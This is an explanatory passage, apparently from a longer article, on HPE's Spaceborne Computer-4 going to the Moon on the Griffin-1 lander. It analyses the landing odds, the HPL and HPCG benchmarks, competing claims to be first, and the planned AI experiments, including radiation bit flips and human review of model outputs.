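Both landers that tipped over were meant to land in the south polar region, one of them on the same mountain as Griffin-1. The only successful landing was on a plain. IM-2 had trouble with its laser altimeter, and the long shadows and the terrain interfered with its camera navigation. Griffin-1 will face the same light and terrain, but it has a Doppler lidar and a second lidar to find hazards. It is also squat and nearly 15 feet (4.6 metres) wide, so it should be harder to tip over than Intuitive Machines' tall landers, although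 a heavy rover on top raises its centre of gravity.

NASA has also become less tolerant of failure. It began CLPS with a "shots on goal" approach, buying many cheap attempts and expecting to lose some. Now that it needs landers for its base, it lends companies its experts and test facilities. Thornton says Astrobotic has tested Griffin-1 far more than Peregrine, which it designed to be cheap and quick.

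A reasonable guess is that Griffin-1, if it reaches the Moon, has between a one-in-three and a two-in-three chance of landing upright. For SBC-4 to run a program from a rover on the lunar surface, the trip, the drive off the lander and the computer's first start must also go well. If each of those three steps has a 90% chance of success, the overall chance is between about 24% and 49%.

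## The benchmarks and the claims to be first

If SBC-4 starts up on the Moon, the HPL and HPCG benchmarks will measure how fast it runs there. The scores will be tiny by supercomputer standards. They will be useful mainly if HPE compares them with the same module's scores on Earth, repeats each benchmark many times and records the conditions during each run.

### High Performance LINPACK

HPL descends from LINPACK, a collection of programs that American researchers wrote in the 1970s to solve equations. The editors of the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, have used LINPACK scores since the first list in 1993.

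HPL solves the system Ax = b, in which A is a square table of n × n known numbers, b is a column of n known numbers, and x stands for the n unknowns. With only two unknowns, the system might be:

4x + 2y = 8

2x + 5y = 12

Subtracting half of the first equation from the second removes x and leaves 4y = 8, so y = 2. Putting that back into the first equation gives x = 1. HPL works in much the same way with thousands of unknowns:

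1. **Build the system.** The program fills A and b with random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. A formula generates them, so the program can produce exactly the same numbers again later. The matrix is dense, meaning that practically none of its entries are zero.
2. **Factor the matrix.** The program removes one unknown after another and in effect rewrites A as the product of two triangular matrices. It swaps rows along the way so that it never divides by a very small number, which would magnify rounding errors.
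3. **Solve.** It finds the last unknown first and works backwards to the others.
4. **Check the answer.** It generates A and b again, multiplies A by the answer, and measures how far the result is from b. This difference is the residual.
5. **Calculate the speed.** It divides the number of arithmetic operations by the time taken.

Nearly all the work is in the factoring. Removing the first unknown changes about n² numbers, with one multiplication and one subtraction each. The next step does the same to (n − 1)² numbers, and so on down to one. The total is

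2 × (n² + (n − 1)² + … + 1) ≈ (2/3)n³ operations.

Suppose n is 20,000. The matrix has 400 million entries of 8 bytes each and fills 3.2 GB of memory. Factoring it takes (2/3) × 20,000³ ≈ 5.3 trillion operations. If SBC-4 ran at 100 gigaflops (100 billion operations per second), it would finish in about 53 seconds. The final solving step adds about 0.015% to the work.

The 100 gigaflops is an assumption, since HPE has not named the chips, but it is realistic and perhaps slightly generous for a small board. HPL uses 64-bit numbers, and the GPUs on such boards are usually very slow at 64-bit arithmetic because AI and graphics need less precision. The CPU might even score higher than the GPU. An HPL result is therefore a poor guide to how fast SBC-4 can run a language model.

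A related benchmark, HPL-MxP, would be more informative about AI. It does the factoring with short, less precise numbers, then corrects the answer in a few extra steps. El Capitan, a supercomputer that HPE built for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, scores about nine times as high on HPL-MxP as on HPL. Coverage of the lunar plan does not mention HPL-MxP.

### What the residual can catch

HPL does not require a residual of exactly zero, because rounding makes that impossible. It calculates

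r = ‖Ax − b‖ / (ε × n × (‖A‖ × ‖x‖ + ‖b‖))

and accepts the answer if r is below 16. The double bars stand for the size of a matrix or column, and ε is the rounding error of a 64-bit number, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶.

This check would catch a badly wrong answer, but it can miss a flipped bit. The permitted error allows for rounding across a whole row of n = 20,000 numbers, so a small change to one of them stays within that limit. At this size, the check would usually catch a flip only if it was in roughly the upper half of an entry's 64 bits.

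Comparing the answer bit by bit with one from an identical computer on the ground would catch the rest, but only if both computers did the operations in the same order, because the order affects rounding.

### High Performance Conjugate Gradients

Fast processors score well on HPL. In the example, the computer uses each number in the matrix for about 13,000 operations on average, so it can load a block of numbers from memory and work on it for a long time. Many scientific programs use each number only once or twice before they need the next. Jack Dongarra, who helped write HPL, and two colleagues introduced HPCG in 2013 to imitate such programs.

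HPCG's equations describe a three-dimensional grid, like those engineers use to calculate how heat spreads through a block of metal. The equation for each point involves only that point and up to 26 nearest neighbours, so the matrix is sparse, with at most 27 nonzero entries in each row. A grid with 104 points along each side, a common size, has about 1.1 million unknowns. Storing the full matrix would take 10 TB, but the nonzero entries and their positions fit in less than 0.4 GB.

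The program does not factor this matrix. It starts with a guess and improves it:

1. It calculates the residual of the current guess.
2. It runs a quick, approximate solver on the residual to estimate the correction. This is the preconditioner, and here it sweeps through the grid forwards and backwards, on the full grid and on three coarser versions.
3. It combines that estimate with the previous direction to get a new one that does not undo earlier progress. This is the "conjugate" part of the name.
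4. It calculates how far to move in that direction, updates the guess, and starts again.

In almost every step, the computer reads the whole matrix from memory. Each entry takes 12 bytes, 8 for the number and 4 for its position, and the computer does only two operations with it. It can therefore do at most about one operation for every 6 bytes it reads, however fast its processor is.

A machine that HPE itself operates, ranked 392nd on the TOP500 list in November 2025, shows the effect. According to TOP500, it reached 3,140 teraflops on HPL, or 90% of its theoretical peak of 3,480, but only 44.6 teraflops on HPCG, or 1.3% of the peak. (A teraflop is 1,000 gigaflops.) Its listed core count fits 64 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, which can each read about 4.8 TB per second, for a total of 307 TB per second. At 6 bytes per operation, that limits the HPCG score to about 51 teraflops. The actual score is 87%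 of that limit, so the processors evidently spent most of the test waiting for memory.

If SBC-4 can read 60 GB per second, which is typical of a small board, the same calculation gives about 9 gigaflops.

### Is it a supercomputer?

HPE (2025) announced that El Capitan had reached 1.809 exaflops on HPL and led both the Top500 and HPCG rankings in November 2025. An exaflop is a million teraflops. By June 2026 it was the second-fastest machine overall, IT Brief UK reported. HPE had by then built three of the five verified exascale systems, which are machines that reach at least one exaflop (HPE, 2026).

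| Machine | HPL (teraflops) | HPCG (teraflops) |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1,809,000 | about 17,400 |
| HPE's machine in 392nd place | 3,140 | 44.6 |
| SBC-4, with the assumptions above | 0.1 | 0.009 |

On these figures, SBC-4 would need about seven months of continuous work to match what El Capitan does on HPL in one second. Even the machine in 392nd place is about 31,000 times as fast as SBC-4. If SBC-4 were actually five times faster than estimated, it would still be far too slow to make the list.

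The gap is smaller per watt. HPE's machine in 392nd place uses 54 kilowatts, so it does about 58 gigaflops per watt. If SBC-4 reached 100 gigaflops on 17 watts, it would do about 6 gigaflops per watt, roughly a tenth as much.

"Supercomputer" has no fixed threshold. It usually means a computer among the fastest of its time, so the standard rises every year. A 100-gigaflop computer would have led the first Top500 list in June 1993, when the fastest machine on it reached about 60 gigaflops. By 2026 standards, it is an ordinary embedded computer, slower than the first Spaceborne Computer, which reached 1.1 teraflops in orbit.

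The label came at least partly from Astrolab. 凤凰网 quotes the company's Jaret Matthews as telling journalists on October 14 that Astrolab would send HPE's first supercomputer to the Moon.

### What running them on the Moon adds

Weaker gravity doesn't change how fast a processor calculates. If SBC-4 runs the same software at the same temperature and voltage on the Moon as on Earth, its score should be nearly the same. One good score from the Moon would show that the computer survived the trip and can finish a demanding job, but HPE could measure its speed in a laboratory on Earth.

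The interesting result is the change from the Earth score. Scores on the same computer vary by perhaps 1% from run to run, so a single pair of runs could not reveal a loss of half a percent. With 32 runs on Earth and 32 on the Moon, the uncertainty in the difference would be about 0.25%, and a loss of half a percent would be barely detectable.

Heat is the most likely cause of a change in speed, because a hot chip slows down to avoid damage. A 53-second run is too short to show this, because the case would warm by only about 1 °C. HPE would have to repeat HPL for an hour or more and check whether later runs are slower.

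Running both benchmarks could help find the cause of a slowdown. If the processor's clock slows by 20%, the HPL score should fall by nearly as much, while the HPCG score may hardly change because HPCG spends most of its time waiting for memory. If HPCG slows more than HPL, the fault is probably in the memory.

Wrong residuals would be evidence of radiation errors, but they could take a long time to appear. Suppose particles flip one bit a day in the memory that holds the matrix, and no error correction repairs it. A computer running HPL continuously would complete about 1,630 runs in that day. If the residual check caught half of the flips, HPE would see one failed run in about 3,300. HPE could get the same information much sooner from the memory's count of corrected errors, if SBC-4 keeps one.

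HPE may still want to run HPL thousands of times, since each run uses only a quarter of a watt-hour at 17 watts. Ten runs a day for 300 days would make 3,000, and if none failed, the true failure rate would very probably be below one in 1,000. Matching the 53,936 runs of the first station computer would take 33 days of continuous work at this problem size, which seems like a lot for a rover with 19 other payloads.

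**Drift over months** is harder to interpret. Digital chips do not usually slow down gradually as they age, because they run at the speed set by a clock until something fails. A year's radiation dose is also too small to wear out a typical chip. A falling score would more probably come from dust on the radiator or a loosened thermal joint. Rising temperatures during the same job would give earlier warning of either problem.

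Engineers can reproduce many of these conditions on Earth, including vacuum, heat, cold, and radiation from particle beams. The best argument for running benchmarks on the Moon is that engineers can't easily reproduce all the conditions together for months, with real dust and a real rover's power supply.

### A test that would separate the causes

A good experiment needs a second SBC-4 on Earth with the same software. Two chips of the same model can differ in speed by a few percent, so HPE should compare each computer with its own earlier score instead of comparing the two scores directly:

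effect of the Moon = (Moon module after / Moon module before) / (Earth module after / Earth module before).

If the lunar module's speed fell from 100 gigaflops to 94, and its twin's fell from 98 to 97 after the same software update, the result would be 0.94 / 0.99 ≈ 0.95, a 5% loss that the update doesn't explain. Running the twin in a vacuum chamber at the rover's temperatures would then separate the effect of heat from other causes.

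HPE should test the module at several temperatures before launch, run both benchmarks as soon as possible after landing, and then repeat them on a fixed schedule and after every hibernation. Matthews expects up to 150 hours of complete darkness at a time, 凤凰网 reports. A long cold spell is more likely to damage a solder joint than a few warm days of computing.

The computer should record its temperatures, voltages, clock speed and corrected errors during every run. HPE also needs particle counts, ideally from a detector on the rover or lander. Without one, it could use data from weather satellites in high orbits around the Earth, which count solar protons continuously. HPE could then check whether errors increase when more particles arrive.

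A solar storm would provide the most useful data, so near the end of the mission HPE could let SBC-4 run through one instead of switching it off.

| Part of the experiment | Has HPE announced it? |
|---|---|
| HPL and HPCG on the lunar surface | Yes |
| The same module's scores before launch | Not in the coverage |
| An identical computer on Earth | Not in the coverage |
| A schedule of repeated runs | Not in the coverage |
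| Logged temperatures and particle counts | Not in the coverage |

HPE may well have planned more than this. Press releases rarely include a test schedule, and the company ran identical computers on Earth alongside its first space station computer. Fišer's account of the release gives only a broad aim, to find out how conditions away from Earth affect powerful computers.

HPE may also have suitable hardware for a twin, if the module that ServeTheHome examined at HPE's conference was a working spare and not a display model.

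### The claims to be first

HPE and Astrolab make several claims to be first, and some are much easier to defend than others. Tom's Hardware quotes HPE's claim to the first HPC benchmarks on the surface of the Moon. Matthews goes further and claims the first GPU and the first AI experiments there. A headline about the FLIP rover also claims the first large language models on the Moon.

The Apollo 11 lander carried a guidance computer to the Moon in 1969, and every robotic lander since then has carried some kind of computer too. HPE doesn't claim that Spaceborne Computer-4 is the first computer there, but "first supercomputer on the Moon" can easily give that impression. The Apollo computer could do about 40,000 additions a second. Even if it did every operation at that speed, the 53-second HPL example would have taken it more than four years, and its working memory of about 4 kilobytes could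 not have held the matrix.

Firefly's Blue Ghost 1 lander carried an experimental computer, RadPC, to the lunar surface in 2025, so SBC-4 will not be the first there either. Montana State University built RadPC to test how a computer made from commercial parts could recover from radiation faults. It ran several copies of the same processor and compared their results. RadPC was much less powerful than SBC-4 should be, but the experiment covered many of the same questions.

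The claim to have run the first HPC benchmarks on the Moon will probably hold if SBC-4 gets there and runs the programs. There is no public record of anyone running HPL or HPCG on the Moon, and earlier lunar computers were poorly suited to either. The claim is rather narrow, because HPL can run on a cheap hobby computer and only the location would be new.

Lonestar, a Florida company that wants to store customers' data on the Moon, is sometimes mentioned as a rival. It tested data storage with software on the IM-1 lander in 2024 and sent a small computer with an 8 TB drive on IM-2 in 2025. Those flights weaken any claim that SBC-4 is the first commercial data-centre hardware sent to the Moon, although storing and returning files is a different task from solving equations.

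HPE's claim also applies only "on the surface," so Firefly's NVIDIA chips, which are to stay in lunar orbit, would not affect it even if they arrived first.

Lunar Outpost, a Colorado company that builds lunar rovers, plans to send an NVIDIA Jetson, a small board with both a CPU and a GPU. If the Jetson starts working on the lunar surface before SBC-4 does, Matthews' claim to the first GPU there will be wrong. Lunar Outpost's engineers could also run HPL on it with little extra effort, which would disprove HPE's claim too.

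A GPU may already have landed on the Moon without anyone announcing it, because many low-power chips, including those in phones, have a small graphics unit that a spacecraft may never use. "First GPU to run AI on the Moon" would be a more careful claim, though Lunar Outpost could still do this first.

The claim to the first AI experiments on the Moon is already wrong unless "AI" has an unusually narrow meaning. The Chang'e 6 rover navigated with neural networks in 2024. A Canadian company, Mission Control, had tried earlier, but the first ispace lander, which carried its image-recognition software, crashed in April 2023 before the software could do its work on the surface.

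The claim to have run the first large language model on the Moon is much stronger than the one about AI in general, because navigation networks are not language models. No earlier lander is publicly known to have run one. The main possible exception is again Lunar Outpost's Jetson, a type of board that can run a small language model. China also publishes little about the software on its lunar spacecraft, so a Chinese team could have done it without HPE knowing.

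On its program page, HPE describes the space station's language model more carefully, as "believed to be the first". The same wording would suit the lunar model.

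## The AI experiments

SBC-4's AI tests range from a search tool for manuals to a program that monitors for hackers. HPE has named the tests but has not disclosed the models, their sizes or the scores that would count as success. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's reporting, describes the language models as specialised and custom-built. They are meant to prove that the technology works reliably in the Moon's extreme environment.

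### Questions about documents

HPE plans to test a language model with retrieval-augmented generation, and NASA plans to test a tuned model that finds and interprets documents stored on board. The tests prepare for a base where astronauts might have to fix a fault without contact with Earth. FLIP carries no crew, and its operators in Hawthorne can keep their own copies of the documents, so nobody will depend on the onboard copies during this mission.

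A typical system of this kind works as follows:

1. **Split the documents.** Before launch, a program cuts the manuals into passages of a few hundred words.
2. **Turn the text into numbers.** A small neural network converts each passage into a list of several hundred numbers. Its training gives passages with similar meanings similar lists.
3. **Match the question.** The same network converts the question, and the program ranks the passages by similarity.
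4. **Write the answer.** The program puts the best few passages in front of the question and passes everything to the language model, which writes an answer based on them.

Suppose someone asks what to do if the radiator gets too hot. This example uses lists of only three numbers to keep the arithmetic short, so the question becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0). Multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results gives their similarity.

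| Passage | Numbers | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the processor if the thermal plate exceeds 60 °C | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| The radiator has a white coating | (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0.77 |
| Charge the batteries only above freezing | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 |

The useful passage ranks first even though it doesn't contain the word "radiator". A plain word index, like the one Booz Allen used on the space station, would have found only the passage about the coating. *HPE is taking AI to the moon* mentions "semantic processing capabilities" in NASA's model, which suggests a search by meaning.

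The language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the computer has to read nearly all the model's parameters from memory. This sets an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / model size.

Assuming a 1.5 GB model and a computer that reads 60 GB per second, the computer could generate at most 60 / 1.5 = 40 tokens per second. A 150-word answer, or about 200 tokens, would take at least 5 seconds. A 1.5 GB model could have about 2.7 billion parameters if each were compressed to 4.5 bits, which is common. At 16 bits per parameter, the same model would take up 5.3 GB, and the computer could generate at most 11 tokens per second.

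The computer has to process the question and the passages before it can start the answer. It processes many tokens at once in this step, so the bottleneck is usually the processor, not the memory. At two operations per parameter per token, 1,500 tokens require about 8 trillion operations. A GPU performing a trillion operations per second would need about 8 seconds.

If heat led the protective software to slow the processor, the 8-second stage would take longer, but the 5-second stage would hardly change. Neither delay would matter much on this flight, because the answers have to wait for a radio slot anyway.

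If the search picks the wrong passage, even an excellent language model will base its answer on the wrong text. The model can also misread the right passage, or make up a plausible answer when the manuals don't cover the question. HPE can measure all of these errors on Earth. Running the system on the Moon also tests the hardware. If the program always picks the most probable next token, identical computers running the same software should normally give the same answer word for word. HPE could run the same 200 questions on an identical computer on Earth, and any difference in the answers would point to a fault.

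### Pictures with black shadows

In the vision tests, a neural network will analyse photographs and return labels such as "rock" or "crater", probably with a position and a confidence score for each. This kind of network detects small patterns such as edges and combines them, layer by layer, into larger shapes. Its designers train it on labelled pictures before the flight.

HPE also wants language models to analyse pictures. *AI e supercalcolo sulla Luna* (Salerno, 2026) likewise describes AI that interprets both documents and images. Such a model turns a picture into a few hundred tokens and answers questions about it in words. Operators could ask it to look for something new by sending one sentence, whereas a labelling network finds only what is on its list. But the language model is slower and usually worse at giving exact positions.

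Photographs from near the lunar pole will be harder to interpret than those most neural networks are trained on. Air scatters sunlight into shadows on Earth, so cameras can record detail there, but nearly all the light in a lunar shadow comes from sunlit ground nearby. Suppose sunlit soil registers as 3,000 on a camera with 4,096 brightness levels, and the ground in a deep shadow is 10,000 times darker. The shadow would register as 0.3, which the camera rounds to 0. A rock, a hole and flat soil in that shadow would all look equally black, and no software could recover the difference from that picture. A longer exposure would show the shadow but turn the sunlit ground pure white, so the rover would have to take several exposures and combine them.

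When the Sun is directly behind the camera, rocks hide their own shadows and the ground looks flat. NASA's *Enabling landers to autonomously identify the safest sites to touch down* mentions steep slopes that are hard to see in lunar lighting.

The shadows also move, because near the pole the Sun circles the horizon once every 29.5 days. A rock's shadow therefore turns about 12 degrees per Earth day. Follett gives the example of a program that compares successive photographs and reports only the changes. Such a program could report every shadow on the site unless its programmers allow for the Sun's position.

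Training pictures are scarce too. The National Academies' *A Science Strategy for the Human Exploration of Mars* (2026) warns that AI systems on other planets may encounter surroundings for which there was no training data, real or even synthetic. A system considered proven may then be closer to a prototype again. In September 2026 NASA and IBM released an open AI model for studying the Moon, along with data for training others, according to Engadget's *NASA and IBM made an AI model for exploring the Moon*. One aim, according to IBM Research, is to count craters to tell how old the surface is. That requires views from above, but a rover's camera may show the same crater as just a thin dark line, so the data may not help FLIP much.

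### From laser points to a map

A lidar needs no sunlight, so it can measure the ground inside a black shadow. It sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. The distance is the speed of light multiplied by half the time, so an echo from a rock 10 metres away returns after 67 billionths of a second. The distance and the direction of the beam together give one point in space, and hundreds of thousands of these points form a point cloud. To make a map from it, a program has to:

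1. **Correct for the rover.** It subtracts the rover's own movement and tilt, so that all the points share one set of coordinates.
2. **Align the scans.** It shifts and turns each new scan until its points lie as close as possible to those of earlier scans.
3. **Fill a grid.** It sorts the points into squares, for example 10 cm wide, and stores a height for each.
4. **Calculate slopes.** If the height rises by 5 cm over 20 cm, the slope is about 14 degrees.
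5. **Mark hazards.** It flags squares that are too steep or too rough for the wheels.

Most of this is geometry and needs no AI, though a neural network can help tell rocks from soil. The map is also far smaller than the data used to make it. A map of 50 by 50 metres with one height for each 10 cm square has 250,000 heights, or 0.5 MB at 2 bytes each. At Blue Ghost's average data rate, it would reach Earth in 5 seconds, whereas a minute of raw points from the car lidar described earlier would take 48 minutes. *HPE is taking AI to the moon* lists terrain analysis and "infrastructure development" among the uses, and a map of slopes could help planners find a flat place for a landing pad.

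If the program misjudges the tilt by 1 degree, flat ground 30 metres away appears about half a metre too high or too low on the map. Aligning the scans reduces such errors, but small mistakes add up as the rover drives, and the Moon has no satellite navigation to correct them. An error of 1% of the distance travelled would put the rover's estimated position 10 metres off after a kilometre.

Gaps between the points are more dangerous. A beam from a lidar 1.5 metres above flat ground hits the ground 30 metres away at an angle of less than 3 degrees. The next beam, pointed 0.2 degrees higher, lands 2.3 metres farther on, so a crater 2 metres wide could fit between them. The program must therefore treat empty squares as unknown, not flat, until the rover gets closer.

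Griffin-1's hazard lidar will depend on similar processing before SBC-4 starts. The lander's computer has to act on its map within seconds, but SBC-4 can redo a failed map the next day.

### The AI services container

The container test is more about how software is delivered than how intelligent a model is. The AI program inside the container waits for requests from other programs, such as labeling a picture, and returns the result. If the container works on a test computer in California, it should work on the Moon without manual adjustment.

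Containers also make updates faster, because engineers build them in layers and can send only the layers that have changed. The operating-system files might form one layer, the AI libraries another, and the model and the application two more. Fernandez told SpaceNews that replacing an entire inference engine (the program that runs a trained model) could take a lot of bandwidth, but that using layers correctly could make it "fast and easy". At 0.8 megabits per second, sending an entire 4 GB container would take 11 hours, but sending only a changed 5 MB application layer would take 50 seconds. Sending a changed 1.5 GB model would still take over 4 hours.

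A container doesn't carry its own hardware drivers, so it can fail if its libraries don't match the computer's GPU driver. It can also run out of memory when another model is already loaded. A damaged layer is easier to handle because container software checks each layer against a digital fingerprint when it arrives. ServerNews also reports that SBC-4 has two mirrored drives, so a second copy may survive if one fails.

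HPE calls the applications "scalable", which usually means that operators can run more copies on more machines when demand grows. FLIP carries only one module, so the flight can show that the packaging works but not that the applications scale.

### FLUID

NASA's FLUID experiment uses federated learning, in which several computers improve a shared model without sending one another their raw data. Each computer trains a copy on its own data and sends only the new parameters to a coordinator. The coordinator combines them and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. Accounts of FLUID mention both one neural network and three models because copies of a single design are trained on data from the Earth, the station and the Moon.

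The standard way of combining the copies, which researchers at Google published in 2017, is a weighted average:

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃).

Here w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the values of the same parameter in the three copies, and n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of examples each copy was trained on. The coordinator applies the formula to every parameter. NASA has not said whether FLUID uses this formula.

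Suppose the Earth copy has learned from 8,000 pictures and has a parameter of 0.50, the station copy has 1,500 pictures and 0.40, and the lunar copy has 500 pictures and 0.90. The average is

(8,000 × 0.50 + 1,500 × 0.40 + 500 × 0.90) / 10,000 = 0.505.

The Moon's pictures hardly affect the result, even though they may be the most unusual and the most useful for a lunar rover. Weighting the sites equally would give 0.60, but then 500 pictures would count as much as 8,000, and the model could get worse on Earth. A common compromise is to share most of the model and let each site keep its own version of the last layers.

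How much data federated learning saves depends on the number of training rounds. If the network has one million parameters of 4 bytes each, it is 4 MB, and each round moves 8 MB between the Moon and Earth, 4 MB each way. Sending 500 compressed photographs of 2 MB each would move 1,000 MB, so federated learning saves data only if it needs fewer than 125 rounds. At Blue Ghost's data rate, the transfers for ten rounds would take 13 minutes, compared with almost 3 hours for the photographs. A 1.5 GB language model would need more than 8 hours of transfer per round, so FLUID's network is probably small.

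Federated learning normally requires each site to train its own copy of the model. If NASA follows that method, FLUID will be the only SBC-4 experiment that trains a model instead of just running one. A low-power GPU can train a network of a million parameters. The published descriptions also fit a simpler plan, in which the rover sends lunar data home and NASA trains the third copy on Earth. That plan would test the coordination between copies, but not the main benefit of federated learning, which is that the raw data doesn't have to be transmitted.

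HPE has tried part of this before. It linked a model on the station with Amazon's cloud, Fernandez told SpaceNews. The station's computer took "a guess at parameters" and sent them down to "the mothership".

The lunar computer will be less reliable than the one on the station. If FLIP loses contact for two weeks, the coordinator has to wait or carry on without it. If it carries on, the lunar copy's parameters will be based on an old version of the model when contact resumes, and averaging them in can undo some of the progress. A corrupted lunar copy could also spoil the shared model at all three sites, so the coordinator should reject any parameter far outside its usual range.

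### Silent Shield

Deloitte's Silent Shield is meant to detect departures from normal behaviour, which could reveal new attacks as well as known ones. Many security programs instead look for the signatures of known attacks. HardverFokusz.hu describes Silent Shield as a neural network, but the fuller reports don't mention this. Deloitte hasn't said what data the program uses on SBC-4, but similar programs typically use log-ins, commands, network traffic and processor load.

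In the simplest version, the software records a quantity for a while and calculates its average and standard deviation, which measures the usual spread. If SBC-4 normally sends 100 messages a minute with a standard deviation of 10, a minute with 160 messages is six standard deviations above average and sets off an alert. A neural network can check many quantities together, so it can detect an unusual combination, such as a log-in at night and a large file transfer, even when each event might be normal by itself. One common type learns to compress and reconstruct normal records. It reconstructs unfamiliar records badly, so a large error suggests something unusual has happened.

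Nobody yet knows how the system normally behaves on the Moon, so the software could mistake the first restart after hibernation, a hot afternoon or a burst of radiation errors for an attack. If it checks the system once a minute and is wrong only once in 1,000 checks, it will raise about 1.4 false alarms a day, or 430 in 300 days, and there may be no real attacks in that time.

If Silent Shield raises no alerts for a year, that could mean nobody attacked or that it missed something. Deloitte can learn more by staging attacks, such as sending commands from an unauthorised account, and counting how many the software detects. An intruder with full control of SBC-4 could switch off any protection running on it, so Silent Shield should send its alerts to Earth or the rover quickly.

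Deloitte has already flown Silent Shield on its own small satellite, Deloitte-1, launched in March 2025. Coverage of the lunar plan gives no detection rates or false-alarm counts from that satellite. The flight is therefore evidence that the software can operate in space, but only weak evidence that it can detect an intruder.

### What a flipped bit does to a model

Neural networks tolerate most flipped bits, because each answer depends on millions of parameters, but a rare flip can ruin a model.

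Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto showed in 2025 that a single flipped bit in a graphics card's memory could cut an image-recognition network's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. Their attack, GPUHammer, accessed certain rows of an NVIDIA card's memory so rapidly that bits flipped in neighbouring rows. Turning on the card's error correction stopped the attack but slowed AI programs by up to 10%. Jingkai Guo, Chaitali Chakrabarti and Deliang Fan reported the same year that one well-chosen flip could make large language models score below random guessing on a multiple-choice test. The altered parameter stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a check for abnormally large values would have missed it.

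These researchers chose their targets, whereas radiation hits bits at random. The damage from a random hit depends heavily on the format of the parameters. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, stores a sign, an exponent and a fraction. If a particle flips the lowest bit of the fraction, the parameter changes by less than 1%. The highest bit of the exponent is by far the most damaging of the 16 bits. Flipping it turns a parameter of 0.01 into about 3 × 10³⁶, and almost any calculation that uses that parameter produces nonsense.

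Compressed models are safer in this respect. A typical 4-bit format stores 32 parameters as small whole numbers with one shared 16-bit scale factor, 144 bits in total. Flipping a bit in one of the small numbers does limited damage. The worst flip, in the highest exponent bit of the scale factor, multiplies all 32 parameters by 65,536, but only one of the 144 bits can cause it.

Suppose that particles flip one bit a day in every 3.2 GB of memory, the same invented rate as in the HPL example, and that a model stays loaded for 300 days without error correction.

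| Version of the same model | Size | Flips in 300 days | Flips of the most dangerous bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | 5.3 GB | about 500 | about 31 |
| 4.5 bits per parameter | 1.5 GB | about 140 | about 1 |

A wildly wrong parameter is easy to notice because it usually makes the model write gibberish. A smaller error may leave the text fluent but make one number wrong. HPE could catch most such damage with little extra computation by calculating a checksum of the loaded parameters before and after each job. If the checksums differed, it would discard the answer and reload the model from a drive. This would not catch a bit flip in the temporary results of a calculation, but running the question twice and comparing the answers probably would.

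### Who acts on the answers

Roser Almenar, who studies AI and space law at the University of Valencia, objects that language models sometimes give wrong or misleading answers, and that in space a seemingly minor mistake can do great harm. MIT Technology Review quoted her in its article on the mission, according to *Media Monitor*. She is right about the models, and working hardware doesn't solve the problem. A language model can misstate a manual even when no bits have flipped, and how serious the error becomes depends on who acts on it.

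SBC-4's output probably won't steer FLIP directly on this flight. HPE and Astrolab haven't said so outright, but the available descriptions suggest it. *Media Monitor* says the models will analyse camera and lidar data "to aid safe navigation", and describes greater autonomy as a possibility for future missions. Follett expects many of the experiments to run in batches, and a program that has to stop a rover at the edge of a crater can't wait for its turn.

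The outputs could still influence the driving indirectly. If operators in Hawthorne choose a route from SBC-4's hazard map and the map omits a crater, the rover could drive a wheel over the crater's edge. An error in the rover's position, as calculated by the JPL program, could have the same result. Operators can limit this risk by checking the map against the original photographs, at least for the stretch they are about to drive.

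NASA's engineers reviewed whatever the AI marked in HPE's glove inspection on the station, so people also stayed in charge there (HPE, *Hewlett Packard Enterprise drives innovation at the extreme edge*, 2022). Kevin Murphy, NASA's acting chief AI officer, told TechTarget that the agency uses generative AI to help with data analysis, engineering, planning and documentation. He contrasted generative AI with earlier AI systems that NASA designed for specific tasks such as navigation.

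In December 2025, NASA's JPL used Anthropic's Claude generative AI models to choose waypoints for two drives of 210 and 246 metres by the Perseverance rover on Mars. The models ran on Earth, and engineers tested the commands on a simulated rover before sending them.

Review on Earth works against the reason for putting the computer on the Moon, because reviewers need pictures sent by radio, and SBC-4 is supposed to reduce the need for those transmissions. This is reasonable for a test flight, but a later rover that drives through a two-week blackout would need its checks on board, such as a simple program that rejects any route steeper than a fixed limit, whatever the language model recommends.
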